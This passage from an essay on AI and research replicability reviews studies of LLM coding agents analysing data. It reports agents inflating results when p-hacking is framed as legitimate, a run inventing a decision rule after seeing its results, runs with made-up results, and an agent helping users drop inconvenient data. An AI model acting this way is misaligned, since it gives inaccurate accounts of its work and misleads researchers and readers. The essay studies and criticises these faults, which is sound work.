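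Journals already need more people to screen papers accurately. *Organization Science* went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Reviewers are also harder to find across journals. Industry data cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* show that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, so an editor who once had to invite about two people for each review now has to invite between four and five. Much of that decline may be unrelated to LLMs, since ChatGPT didn't exist for most of the period.

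Reviewers are using LLMs too. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. They found no sign that these reviews had changed editors' decisions. But questions about the sample and the exclusions are the most likely to uncover a fragile result, so if fewer reviewers ask them, specification search will get easier to hide.

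The editors searched other journals for manuscripts they had rejected and found very few, probably because most were still under review. Of those with AI scores above 70%, 1.9% had been published, none in a selective journal, compared with 0.8% of those that scored below 15%. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, so this is weak evidence. The forecast samples "established" journals, and its result could depend a good deal on how selective a journal must be to count as established.

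### Thousands of extra papers from nine datasets

In health research, formulaic papers have clearly passed peer review. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted articles that used any of 36 large health datasets, most of which outside researchers can easily obtain. For each dataset with enough articles, they extended the 2014–2022 trend forward and looked for years in which the actual count departed from it.

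Nine datasets stood out. The number of articles using them rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The earlier trend would have given about 11,400 in 2025. The excess of 11,577 articles was half of the 2025 total. Articles on genomics, the comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold.

The titles also became more alike. The share of articles based on CDC WONDER, a US public health database, that had the word "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Output from the nine datasets grew 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold in the rest of the world.

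Spick and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced articles, have contributed to the growth in papers by using AI. But they looked at trends and titles and did not assess individual articles. They say it is hard to distinguish a paper mill from many separate researchers using LLMs in the same way, and that some of the growth has innocent causes, such as UK Biobank releasing new data.

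The extra papers might lower the replication rate or raise it, depending on how many report chance findings and how many report real links, which nobody has measured. Suppose a health survey covers 200 possible causes and 50 diseases, and none of them are linked. About 500 of the 10,000 pairs will still be significant by chance. Someone with a template could write an article about each, and nearly all would fail to replicate in the next wave of the survey. But real surveys contain many links like the one between books and school grades. An article reporting that people with a certain blood ratio have more diabetes could replicate every time and still be worthless as a guide to what causes diabetes.

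Most of these articles are also outside the social and behavioural journals in the forecast. Three surveys of ageing on the list are more relevant, because economists and sociologists use them too. Articles based on the Chinese survey nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while those based on its American and European counterparts didn't increase. Researchers everywhere could use much the same LLMs, so access to data and a capable model is evidently not enough to cause a surge in articles. Someone also has to find a template that journals will accept and have a reason to use it hundreds of times.

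### Four theories for every result

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) deliberately built such a template in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* to show how easily LLMs could mass-produce hypotheses invented after seeing the results. They began with 31,460 signals that might predict share returns, each made by combining figures from company accounts. Removing duplicates and signals with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 predicted returns at the 5% significance level in the simplest test. Stricter tests cut the number to 183, and comparison with more than 200 predictors already in the literature cut it to 96.

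Then an LLM named each surviving signal and wrote complete papers about it. Each paper had an economic theory to explain the pattern and citations to support the theory, but the LLM made up some of the citations. The later version, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, had 95 signals and four papers for each signal, each with a different theory. The 380 papers took roughly 12 hours to produce, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

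The statistics came from conventional code, not the LLM, so whether the findings replicate depends on how well the screening worked. The screening was much stricter than a single significance test, but it started from 17,074 signals. Even if it let through only 0.5% of worthless signals, about 85 would pass by luck. Only returns from later years can show whether the signals that passed are real.

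The four papers about each pattern will replicate or fail together, depending on whether the pattern persists in later years. A replication project that sampled these papers would therefore be testing only 95 findings, and its margin of error would be about twice what it would be if the papers were independent. It would not test the theories, which are what the LLM contributed. The four theories about a pattern differ, and all of them may be wrong even if the pattern persists.

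Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a 2024 study by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, which found that predictors from data mining and predictors from peer-reviewed papers both kept only about half of their predictive power outside the original sample. In a field where people already search this hard for predictors, papers from an automated pipeline might replicate about as often as the existing literature. The risk that automation lowers replication rates is greater in fields where testing a hypothesis used to take months of work and researchers can now test hundreds on data others have already collected.

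## Do AI analysts give the same answer to the same data?

If thousands of researchers use the same few models to analyse their data, the same mistakes could appear in all their papers. LLMs often get the same test questions wrong, but analysing a dataset takes dozens of decisions, and a model can make them differently each time it runs. Researchers have run many-analyst studies with AI in place of human teams to find out how much the analyses vary.

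### How much human teams disagree

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams of social scientists whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. All the teams received the same immigration figures and survey data from 31 countries, including six questions about what governments should provide. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, so nobody needed a significant result to be published.

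The teams ran 1,253 statistical models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. About a quarter showed immigration significantly reducing support, and 17% showed it significantly increasing it. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

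Breznau and colleagues then recorded the teams' decisions and found that the common ones explained only 2.6% of the variation in estimates. Adding the teams' expertise and attitudes to the analysis still left 95% unexplained.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, not one, since they could combine different measures of immigration with any of six outcomes. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that social scientists commonly start as these teams did, with a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's objection also can't account for most of the spread, because the choices of outcome and immigration measure were among the decisions that explained little of it.

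In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues gave 164 teams the same record of 720 million trades in European share-index futures. Each team estimated six annual trends, such as the change in market efficiency. The middle half of the efficiency estimates ran from −6.2% to +0.5% a year. Menkveld and colleagues call the width of that range, 6.7 percentage points, the *nonstandard error*.

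An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers drew a new sample. A nonstandard error measures how much it varies between analysts who have the same sample but choose different methods. In symbols, team j's estimate is

X_j = e_j + ε_j

where e_j is the answer the team's method would give with unlimited data and ε_j is sampling error. The nonstandard error is the interquartile range of these estimates, the distance between the value that a quarter of them fall below and the value that three quarters fall below. Some sampling error remains in it, because different methods react differently to the same sample, but that part shrinks as the sample grows.

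For market efficiency, the typical standard error was 2.5 points. Sampling error of that size would by itself give independent estimates an interquartile range of about 3.4 points. The choice of method therefore created about as much uncertainty as sampling did, yet a normal paper reports only the standard error. Most teams underestimated how much they would disagree. Their disagreement fell by 47% after they read reviewers' comments, saw the five best-rated papers and revised their estimates.

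### One model against 164 teams

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the finance task to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran. The estimates, in percent a year, compare with the human ones like this:

| Trend | Human median | AI median | Human nonstandard error | AI nonstandard error |
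|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realised bid-ask spread (traders' gross profit from supplying liquidity) | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of trading | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Realised spread on clients' orders | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Market orders as a share of clients' orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

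The AI estimates varied less than the human ones for three trends, about as much for one, and more for two. This is weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests when it says that AI analyses were markedly less dispersed. A second comparison gives stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues reduced every analysis to a short list of key decisions and recalculated the estimate those decisions would give. The AI estimates then varied less than the human ones for all six trends, and their interquartile range was zero for two.

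In that comparison, the AI analyses also gave different answers from the human teams on some of the more complex questions. For market efficiency, the median AI estimate was +3.5% a year, compared with −4.8% for the human teams. GPT-5.2 usually fitted a straight line to the data, almost never used daily figures and rarely removed outliers, whereas the human teams' choices were more evenly split.

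AI analysts can differ from humans without being wrong. Many human teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next, which can show a large trend where there is none. If a measure doubles one day and halves the next, it ends where it began, but its daily changes of +100% and −50% average +25%. Multiplied by 250 trading days, that is a trend of 6,250% a year. Menkveld (2026), in a blog post also titled *AI “Errors”*, notes that the AI analyses have no such extreme estimates and calls this a benevolent error, because it undoes a bias.

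Donovan (2026), commenting on the paper, points out that the lower spread may partly result from comparing one model with many people. A fairer comparison would be with one researcher doing the same analysis on different days. Huang and colleagues found that other OpenAI models made similar choices, but only a test of models from different companies can show whether LLMs in general do.

### Two coding agents against 20 teams

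*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on Breznau's immigration question. It compared 20 runs each of Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) with 20 randomly chosen human teams. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the finance study, the agents could open the data. In each run, the agent planned its analysis, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion without help.

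| | 20 human teams | 20 Claude Code runs | 20 Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significant and in line with the hypothesis | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significant in the opposite direction | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Median similarity of two models in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

Each team or run counts equally in the percentages. The similarity score is the number of decisions two models share divided by the number in either model. If two models have ten decisions each and share six, their score is 6/14, or 0.43.

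Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents don't collapse towards one standard analysis, that Codex matches the diversity of human teams, and that Claude Code exceeds it. This holds for the number of models, but the similarity scores support it less. Two Codex models typically had much more in common than two human ones. A Claude Code model and a Codex model had a median similarity of 0.55, so even agents from rival companies resembled each other more than the human teams did. The largest set of identical models contained 18 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and three for the human teams.

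Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries. In half of its runs, Claude Code used the 13-country sample from a well-known earlier study of the question, as did 30% of Codex runs and 25% of the human teams. Only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the teams. The agents were free to search the web and had a data file from the earlier study, which may have drawn them towards its methods. (The human teams knew the study too, because their first task was to reproduce it.)

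Despite these differences, the estimates were mostly close. For the survey questions on jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's results differed significantly from the human ones. The clearest exception was a scale that combines several survey questions. Both agents' estimates for it differed from the human ones in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions. If that choice introduces a bias, checking Claude Code's work with Codex won't reveal it.

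### Asking for support changed the verdict

In the first experiment, two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policies. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment but told both agents to try different defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

With this instruction, 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs supported the hypothesis, but the estimates changed far less. The share of estimates that were significant and in line with the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%. That rise could easily be chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a real shift of that size. For Codex, the share rose from 23% to 25%, and the number of supportive conclusions rose from three to five.

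Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by omitting the rule that would have determined whether the hypothesis was supported. Under a strict plan, for example, the hypothesis might count as supported only if at least four of the six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Ten of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under the normal prompt, compared with two under the confirmatory prompt. Of the 12 runs that set no criterion, at least ten declared the hypothesis supported. In a few others, Claude Code loosened its standards, and in one of these it made up a counting rule after seeing that 16 of 18 effects were in the hypothesized direction.

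Human teams' conclusions don't closely follow their statistical results either. In Breznau's study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues report that 8 of 72 human teams declared support, but Breznau's own count is 23 of 89 conclusions, so comparisons between human and AI verdicts need some care. Nobody has given human teams the confirmatory instruction.

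Estimates and verdicts changed little when the agents were simply told that they believed the hypothesis, but other experiments have tested this more directly by giving agents opposing beliefs.

The flipped verdicts matter less for the replication rate than the number of statistical models run, because replicators test a particular statistical result rather than a paper's overall conclusion. Even without encouragement, a typical Claude Code run produced about ten significant estimates in line with the hypothesis. An author who wanted a positive paper could report one of these in the abstract and put the rest in an appendix, without altering any estimates.

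### AI reviewers changed the analyses but not the spread

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents analyze ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the US stock market. A hundred used the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated six trends. The human teams in the finance study also estimated six, but only one was the same.

The agents agreed more closely when the question was worded more precisely. The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, with a nonstandard error of only 0.4 points. When the instructions asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 measured it in shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both groups were right, because the share price had risen a lot. The nonstandard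 error was 10.7 points overall but at most 0.25 within either group.

Two papers based on these runs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether trading had grown, and both could replicate. Repeating the dollar analysis on another market with rising prices might show growth again, and repeating the share analysis might show decline again. Such differences affect robustness much more than replicability.

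Sonnet and Opus agents tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used one standard statistic, autocorrelation, and every Opus agent used another, the variance ratio. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a later paper on the same experiment, Gao and Xiao (2026) attribute much of the variation in results to such differences between models, but their earlier figures don't support this for most of the trends. The choice between Sonnet and Opus explains 45% of the variation for the quoted spread, but 13% or less for each of the four other trends with a reported figure. A good deal of disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same model.

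The later paper also reports a check with 35 Codex agents. They agreed with Claude Code almost exactly on the quoted spread, but 34 of the 35 measured trading volume in shares. Two randomly chosen Codex agents would therefore pick the same volume measure about 94% of the time, compared with 52% for two Claude Code agents. If every economist used Codex, nearly every paper on the question would report that trading had declined.

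All 150 Claude Code agents estimated their trends by fitting a line over time, and 85% did nothing about outliers. None averaged relative changes, the method that 58% of the human finance teams had used. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this uniformity. But GPT-5.2 had shown similar tendencies with different data, which it could not see.

After this first round, two AI reviewers commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. In response to the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure. But about as many moved away from the typical estimate as towards it, and the nonstandard errors stayed almost the same.

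Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five best-rated reports. Among agents using the same measure, the spread often fell by 80% to 99%, apparently because the agents copied the reports. To measure trading volume, two of the reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had counted dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents that switched probably had no good reason for their original choice. For market efficiency, the examples more than doubled the spread because the agents copied a new measure inconsistently.

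Human researchers saw good examples too, so imitation may also explain part of the 47% fall in their disagreement. For both people and AI agents, agreement is weaker evidence when they have seen each other's work than when they worked alone. If a journal asked five AI agents to discuss a paper until they agreed, their agreement might reflect one agent's opinion that the other four had copied.

The second half of *When AI Analysts Disagree* tries to use this variety to test published findings. One agent lists possible choices for a published analysis, another removes the invalid ones, and a script runs combinations of the rest. Gao and Xiao applied this to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Counting the stronger result where a paper had two, the effect kept its published direction in more than 90% of specifications for six of the ten papers, but stayed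 statistically significant in most specifications for only two of the ten.

It would be unfair to conclude from this that the agents did much worse than the human analysts in SCORE, whose reanalyses reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. The ten papers were not a random sample, and the agents decided which choices were valid and often used a stricter significance test than the one in the original paper.

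### The same prompt, run again

Part of the variation is due to chance. An LLM usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely one. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task suited to a junior analyst: combine 12 files of government appointments in a Canadian province, calculate how often people were reappointed, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They used two ways of prompting and up to four temperatures, for a total of 480 attempts.

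Repeated attempts with identical settings gave slopes of different sizes and sometimes different signs, even at a temperature of zero, where one would expect the model to repeat itself. Most of the differences came from how the model prepared the data. In some attempts it left out files, and in others it broke ties differently when sorting, which changed who counted as a reappointment. Few authors would mention such details in a paper.

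Most attempts nevertheless found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, so the choice of attempt would rarely have changed the conclusion. The models also wrote their code in one go, whereas current agents can inspect their results and correct mistakes. But in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which tested such agents on three datasets, independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the hypothesis was supported. Screening out invalid analyses reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it.

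Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies, and reporting the distribution of results. That would help if researchers reported the whole distribution, but they could instead rerun a prompt ten times and report only the best answer, which is a very easy form of specification search.

### Varied analyses can still share a mistake

In these experiments, AI agents disagreed with each other, sometimes as much as people do, and even a single model gave a range of answers. This is evidence against the strongest version of the homogenisation worry, that everyone who uses an LLM gets the same answer. It also makes an error correlation close to 1 hard to defend for studies that use AI only for the analysis.

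A wide spread of answers doesn't show that the errors cancel out. Suppose the true effect in a dataset is zero, and 20 agents report effects between 1 and 5. Their answers vary widely, but all of them are too high. The formula for the effective number of studies needs the correlation between errors, and nobody can calculate an error without knowing the right answer. The immigration and finance studies used real data, where the right answer is unknown, so they measure only how much the analysts' answers differ from each other.

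Habits that all the agents share are especially hard to detect from the spread of their results. If every agent ignores outliers, that decision adds nothing to the spread, however much it distorts the results. Huang and colleagues could spot such habits only because 164 human teams had done the same task before LLMs were in common use. Future comparisons may lack a human group that worked without AI.

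The experimenters also chose the questions and supplied the data. Agents may propose a narrow range of questions even if they analyse a given question in many ways, as suggested by how rarely LLMs propose null hypotheses. Varying the analysis also won't fix a faulty timing script or a badly worded survey.

Researchers could run a better test by planting known effects in realistic datasets and giving the datasets to AI agents and to people working without AI. They could then measure how often two analysts make the same error, and whether agents do so more often than people. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to assume that AI analyses are moderately correlated, with more overlap between runs of one model than between models from different companies.

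### Crowded topics and shared errors

AI could also narrow science by drawing researchers to the same subjects. The largest study of this is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). From the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural-science papers, they identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. They placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how much of it random batches covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less space than batches of other papers.

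The difference is small but appeared in all six disciplines. Hao and colleagues found that it was related to data availability and largely unrelated to a topic's earlier popularity or funding. Most of the AI in their sample was older machine learning, which needs a lot of data, and they call their results for the LLM period preliminary. They didn't study the social sciences. An LLM can help with a small interview study as easily as with a huge database, so LLMs may not narrow topics in the same way.

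Crowded topics and shared errors are different problems. If a hundred labs all study goal writing, each with its own timing script and participants, their errors are largely independent. But a hundred labs studying different topics may all get wrong results if they use the same faulty script. In the formula for the effective number of studies, crowding increases n, the number of studies of a question, while shared error increases ρ.

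Crowding alone needn't change the replication rate either. Its effect depends on whether popular topics contain more true hypotheses than neglected ones, which Hao and colleagues didn't examine. The two problems combine when researchers crowd into a topic and also use the same data. If 20 teams search the same survey, they may all find the same accidental pattern and seem to confirm one another until someone surveys new people.

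## Do AI analysts find the result someone wants?

When AI analysts disagree about the same data, a researcher has several results to choose from. The effect on the replication rate depends on whether an agent will help the researcher pick a statistically significant one, and whether it does so without being asked.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents on four published political science papers. The papers had null or nearly null results, so a large significant effect would be a warning sign. The researchers wrote eight prompts that varied in how they framed the task and how much pressure they put on the agent to find a significant result. They ran each prompt ten times on each paper with each agent, for a total of 640 sessions.

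Both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused when a prompt openly asked for p-hacking. But when a prompt presented p-hacking as a legitimate way of reporting uncertainty, both agents tried many specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was worse in observational studies than in randomised experiments, which leave an analyst fewer choices.

The refusals therefore depended on how the user described the search. That is weak protection, because few researchers would call their own work p-hacking, even to themselves.

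Some evidence suggests that people at work do ask AI analysts for the results they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent for A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. Some users asked it to find a favourable stretch of days, or a reason to drop an inconvenient one. In a number of sessions the agent complied, for example by recommending that they remove readings from bad days. The team behind the agent now audits completed sessions for such requests.

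Later experiments used newer models but ran different tests. Alizadeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their confirmatory prompt reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. A November 2026 study of search in randomised experiments covered twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. Neither study shows whether the refusals have become harder to get around.

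Better models alone may not solve the problem. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave fourteen models simulated data on prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger, so they knew the right answer. The models most likely to find it under neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt included a hint about the desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the result the user wants. But a more capable model might also be better at recognising that a hint is irrelevant, and fourteen models are too few to establish which effect will be stronger as models improve.

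### Giving the analyst an attitude

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* varied the analyst's attitude in a larger experiment of 4,946 runs. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

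The experiment used four models and five personas. One persona was neutral, one thought the hypothesis implausible and one thought it plausible. The fourth was told to find the most supportive analysis that was still defensible, and the fifth to get a supportive result by almost any means.

Agents declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the most aggressive persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming. The difference between the sceptic and the believer was modest, so telling an agent what to expect mattered much less than telling it to search.

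A separate LLM then audited every run. It read the whole transcript, including the code and the intermediate results, and rejected these shares of the runs:

| Persona | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Believing | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Told to find support | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Told to find support at almost any cost | 57% | 48% | 84% |

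The audit caught much of the aggressive searching, but results from the runs that passed still leaned towards the hypothesis. It also rejected more than a fifth of the runs in which nobody had asked for anything improper. Some of those runs contained made-up results or estimated the wrong quantity.

Since nobody knows whether the three hypotheses are true, the experiment can't show how many of the extra positive verdicts were wrong. It does show that seeking confirmation affected the statistics as well as the wording. On the hypotheses about referees and programmers, the two confirmation-seeking personas produced visibly smaller p-values than the others. On the television news hypothesis, the p-values were widely scattered for every persona.

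### Exploring and selecting

A researcher can slant a result by choosing which analyses to run or which to report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) separated the two by logging everything its agents did.

The experiment used four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question had two personas with opposing beliefs, and 20 agents were assigned to each persona. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, looking at the results of each round before starting the next, and then picked one of its 100 analyses to report. This produced 160 reports.

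The opposing personas reported different results on all four questions. For immigration, the agents can be compared with human analysts, because 42 teams in Breznau's many-analyst study had a recorded stance on the issue. On average, human teams on the two sides differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes for each extra percentage point of immigrants. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% as much.

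Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the following rounds as they explored different approaches, and diverged further when each agent selected what to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the difference on every question.

The agents' notes show how exploration became slanted. Two agents on opposite sides ran nearly the same simple regression and saw nearly the same small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as consistent evidence. The pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned a more elaborate model. Either reaction would look sensible in a methods section. The pro-immigration agents also more often measured immigration by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often by the number of immigrants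 already in the country, which tended to give negative ones.

A journal could deal with selection by making authors report every analysis they ran, but that wouldn't fix slanted exploration, because the full list would be slanted too.

Alizadeh and colleagues and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* both found that a stated belief had little effect on its own. Miao's result may differ partly because the agents had to run 100 analyses and then choose a single headline number. Comparing two opposite beliefs also produces a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

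Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any true link with welfare attitudes. The opposing personas still differed by 0.008, so some of the gap did not come from real effects. A second agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, produced similar gaps on the original data.

The agents diverged even more in statistical significance than in the size of their estimates. Their average test statistics differed by 5.7 between the two sides, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A single result is significant when its statistic is above about 2 or below about -2. The gap in significance is more worrying for replication than the gap in estimates, because journals favor significant results. However, the human teams didn't need a significant result, and researchers who do need one might have diverged more.

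A full run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Reviewers who see only the final analysis

Most of these slanted reports would have looked fine to a journal's reviewers. An AI reviewer using a different company's model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also checked each report in a sample of 40, without knowing that an AI had written the analyses. In 31 of the 40 cases, at least two of the three passed the report.

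"No major error" is a lenient standard, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. On average, a single reviewer passed only 69% of the analyses. But the pass rate was about the same for both sides of each question, so reviewing the reports did not narrow the gap between the two sides.

These reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, with about as much detail as a typical paper gives. The auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* saw full transcripts and rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking personas. The results aren't directly comparable, because the agents in those runs had been told to search for support and Miao's had not. Still, readers can't object to 99 unreported analyses if they don't know about them.

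### Faults that appear when nobody asks

An agent can produce a false positive even when its user isn't hoping for a particular result. The clearest measurement comes from *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They built experiments from real databases by randomly assigning customers and other units to a treatment that did nothing, so every significant result was false.

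Eleven LLMs each analysed 240 of these experiments. A model had ten rounds to improve its analysis, and in each round could change which background characteristics it adjusted for. It received the estimated effect and confidence interval each time, and at the end it chose which analysis to report. The models were asked only whether the effect was significant.

The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments, when a valid procedure would do so in 5%. The rate ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% across models. Their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, already had a false-positive rate of 7.5%, so searching accounts for a bit more than half of the excess over 5%.

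Similar problems appear in finance. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents simulated data and asked whether a variable could predict share returns. When it couldn't, all four produced false positives more often than a conventional test did. Adding a one-sentence instruction specifying a 5% significance level reduced false positives for the three commercial agents, but also made them miss more real predictors. The instruction seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at distinguishing real predictors from false ones.

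Agents also choose the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents may make subtle mistakes even when the hypothesis is well defined and their only task is to produce a valid p-value. These mistakes can hide true effects as well as create false ones, so their net impact on the replication rate is less clear than that of searching.

The faults accumulate when an agent does the whole study. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which take a research idea and return a finished paper, for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and picking the best result after the fact. It found several of these faults, with varying severity. Both systems did machine-learning research, where the equivalent of a significant result is a better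 score than competing methods, but picking the best result after the fact is the same fault in any field.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers (84%). This isn't an estimate of how many of the papers' findings are false, because a defect can leave a paper's main result intact. Brodeur and colleagues also found many faults in psychology articles written by humans, but they defined faults differently and checked papers that had passed peer review.

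### People search too, but agents can leave a record

Human researchers were searching through specifications long before they had AI agents. Miao and colleagues tried to measure how much they did so. They judged how unusual each human result was by comparing it with 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that their agents had run and that had passed review.

Their measure is called the *m-value* (unrelated to m, the number of independent analyses in the publication model). Suppose agents run 1,000 acceptable analyses and 20 give a result at least as negative as the one in a published paper. The m-value is twice that 2% share, or 0.04. Doubling the share allows for results that are extreme in the other direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test. A low m-value means few other acceptable analyses would have given such a strong result.

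Of 897 results from human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had reported typical analyses. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

That may be right, but a result can also be unusual among AI analyses because the human knew something the agents didn't, or had different habits. About a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried. Rebuilding the comparison with Codex gave nearly the same m-values, which suggests that the choice of agent matters little, but both agents could share the same habits.

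Jessica Hullman (2026) raises a more basic objection to counting analyses in this way. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, she describes having Claude Code rerun one of her own studies with many variations. Claude Code summarised them by how often the result was significant. Hullman points out that this frequency has no clear meaning, because the variations are not random draws from anything. She was writing before the m-value existed, but the objection applies to it. If agents happen to try thirty versions of a bad analysis and three of a good one, a correct result from the good one will look extreme. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is relative to the set of analyses that produced it.

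The stronger reply is that agents can record the analyses they try, which people rarely do. Claude Code, for example, keeps a log of its work on a project, including work the user later abandoned. Luo and colleagues found that faults in AI-generated research were much easier to detect from logs and code than from the finished paper. A journal that required the logs could check how many analyses the agent ran before the one reported.

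Agent logs could show how an author searched for a result, but so far this is mostly a possibility. The author holds the log and can delete it or submit only the last session. Someone also has to read it, although an LLM auditor could do the first pass. Without a rule that authors must hand over complete logs, agents already make searching easier, but reviewers may have no way to see it.

### When the LLM does the measuring

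Many social scientists use LLMs to create data as well as to analyse it. A political scientist might use an LLM to label 50,000 speeches as populist or not, then test whether populism rises in recessions. The model and the wording of the prompt are then analytic choices, and they can change the labels enough to change the result.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. About one conclusion in three was wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. The errors included false positives, missed effects and effects in the wrong direction. More accurate models made fewer errors, but even very accurate labels didn't remove the risk, particularly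 for results near the significance threshold.

Those mistakes are unintentional, but Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher could deliberately make almost anything look significant with a few models and a handful of reworded prompts. Having people label some of the data helped. Statistical corrections were less useful because they reduced false positives but made researchers miss more real effects.

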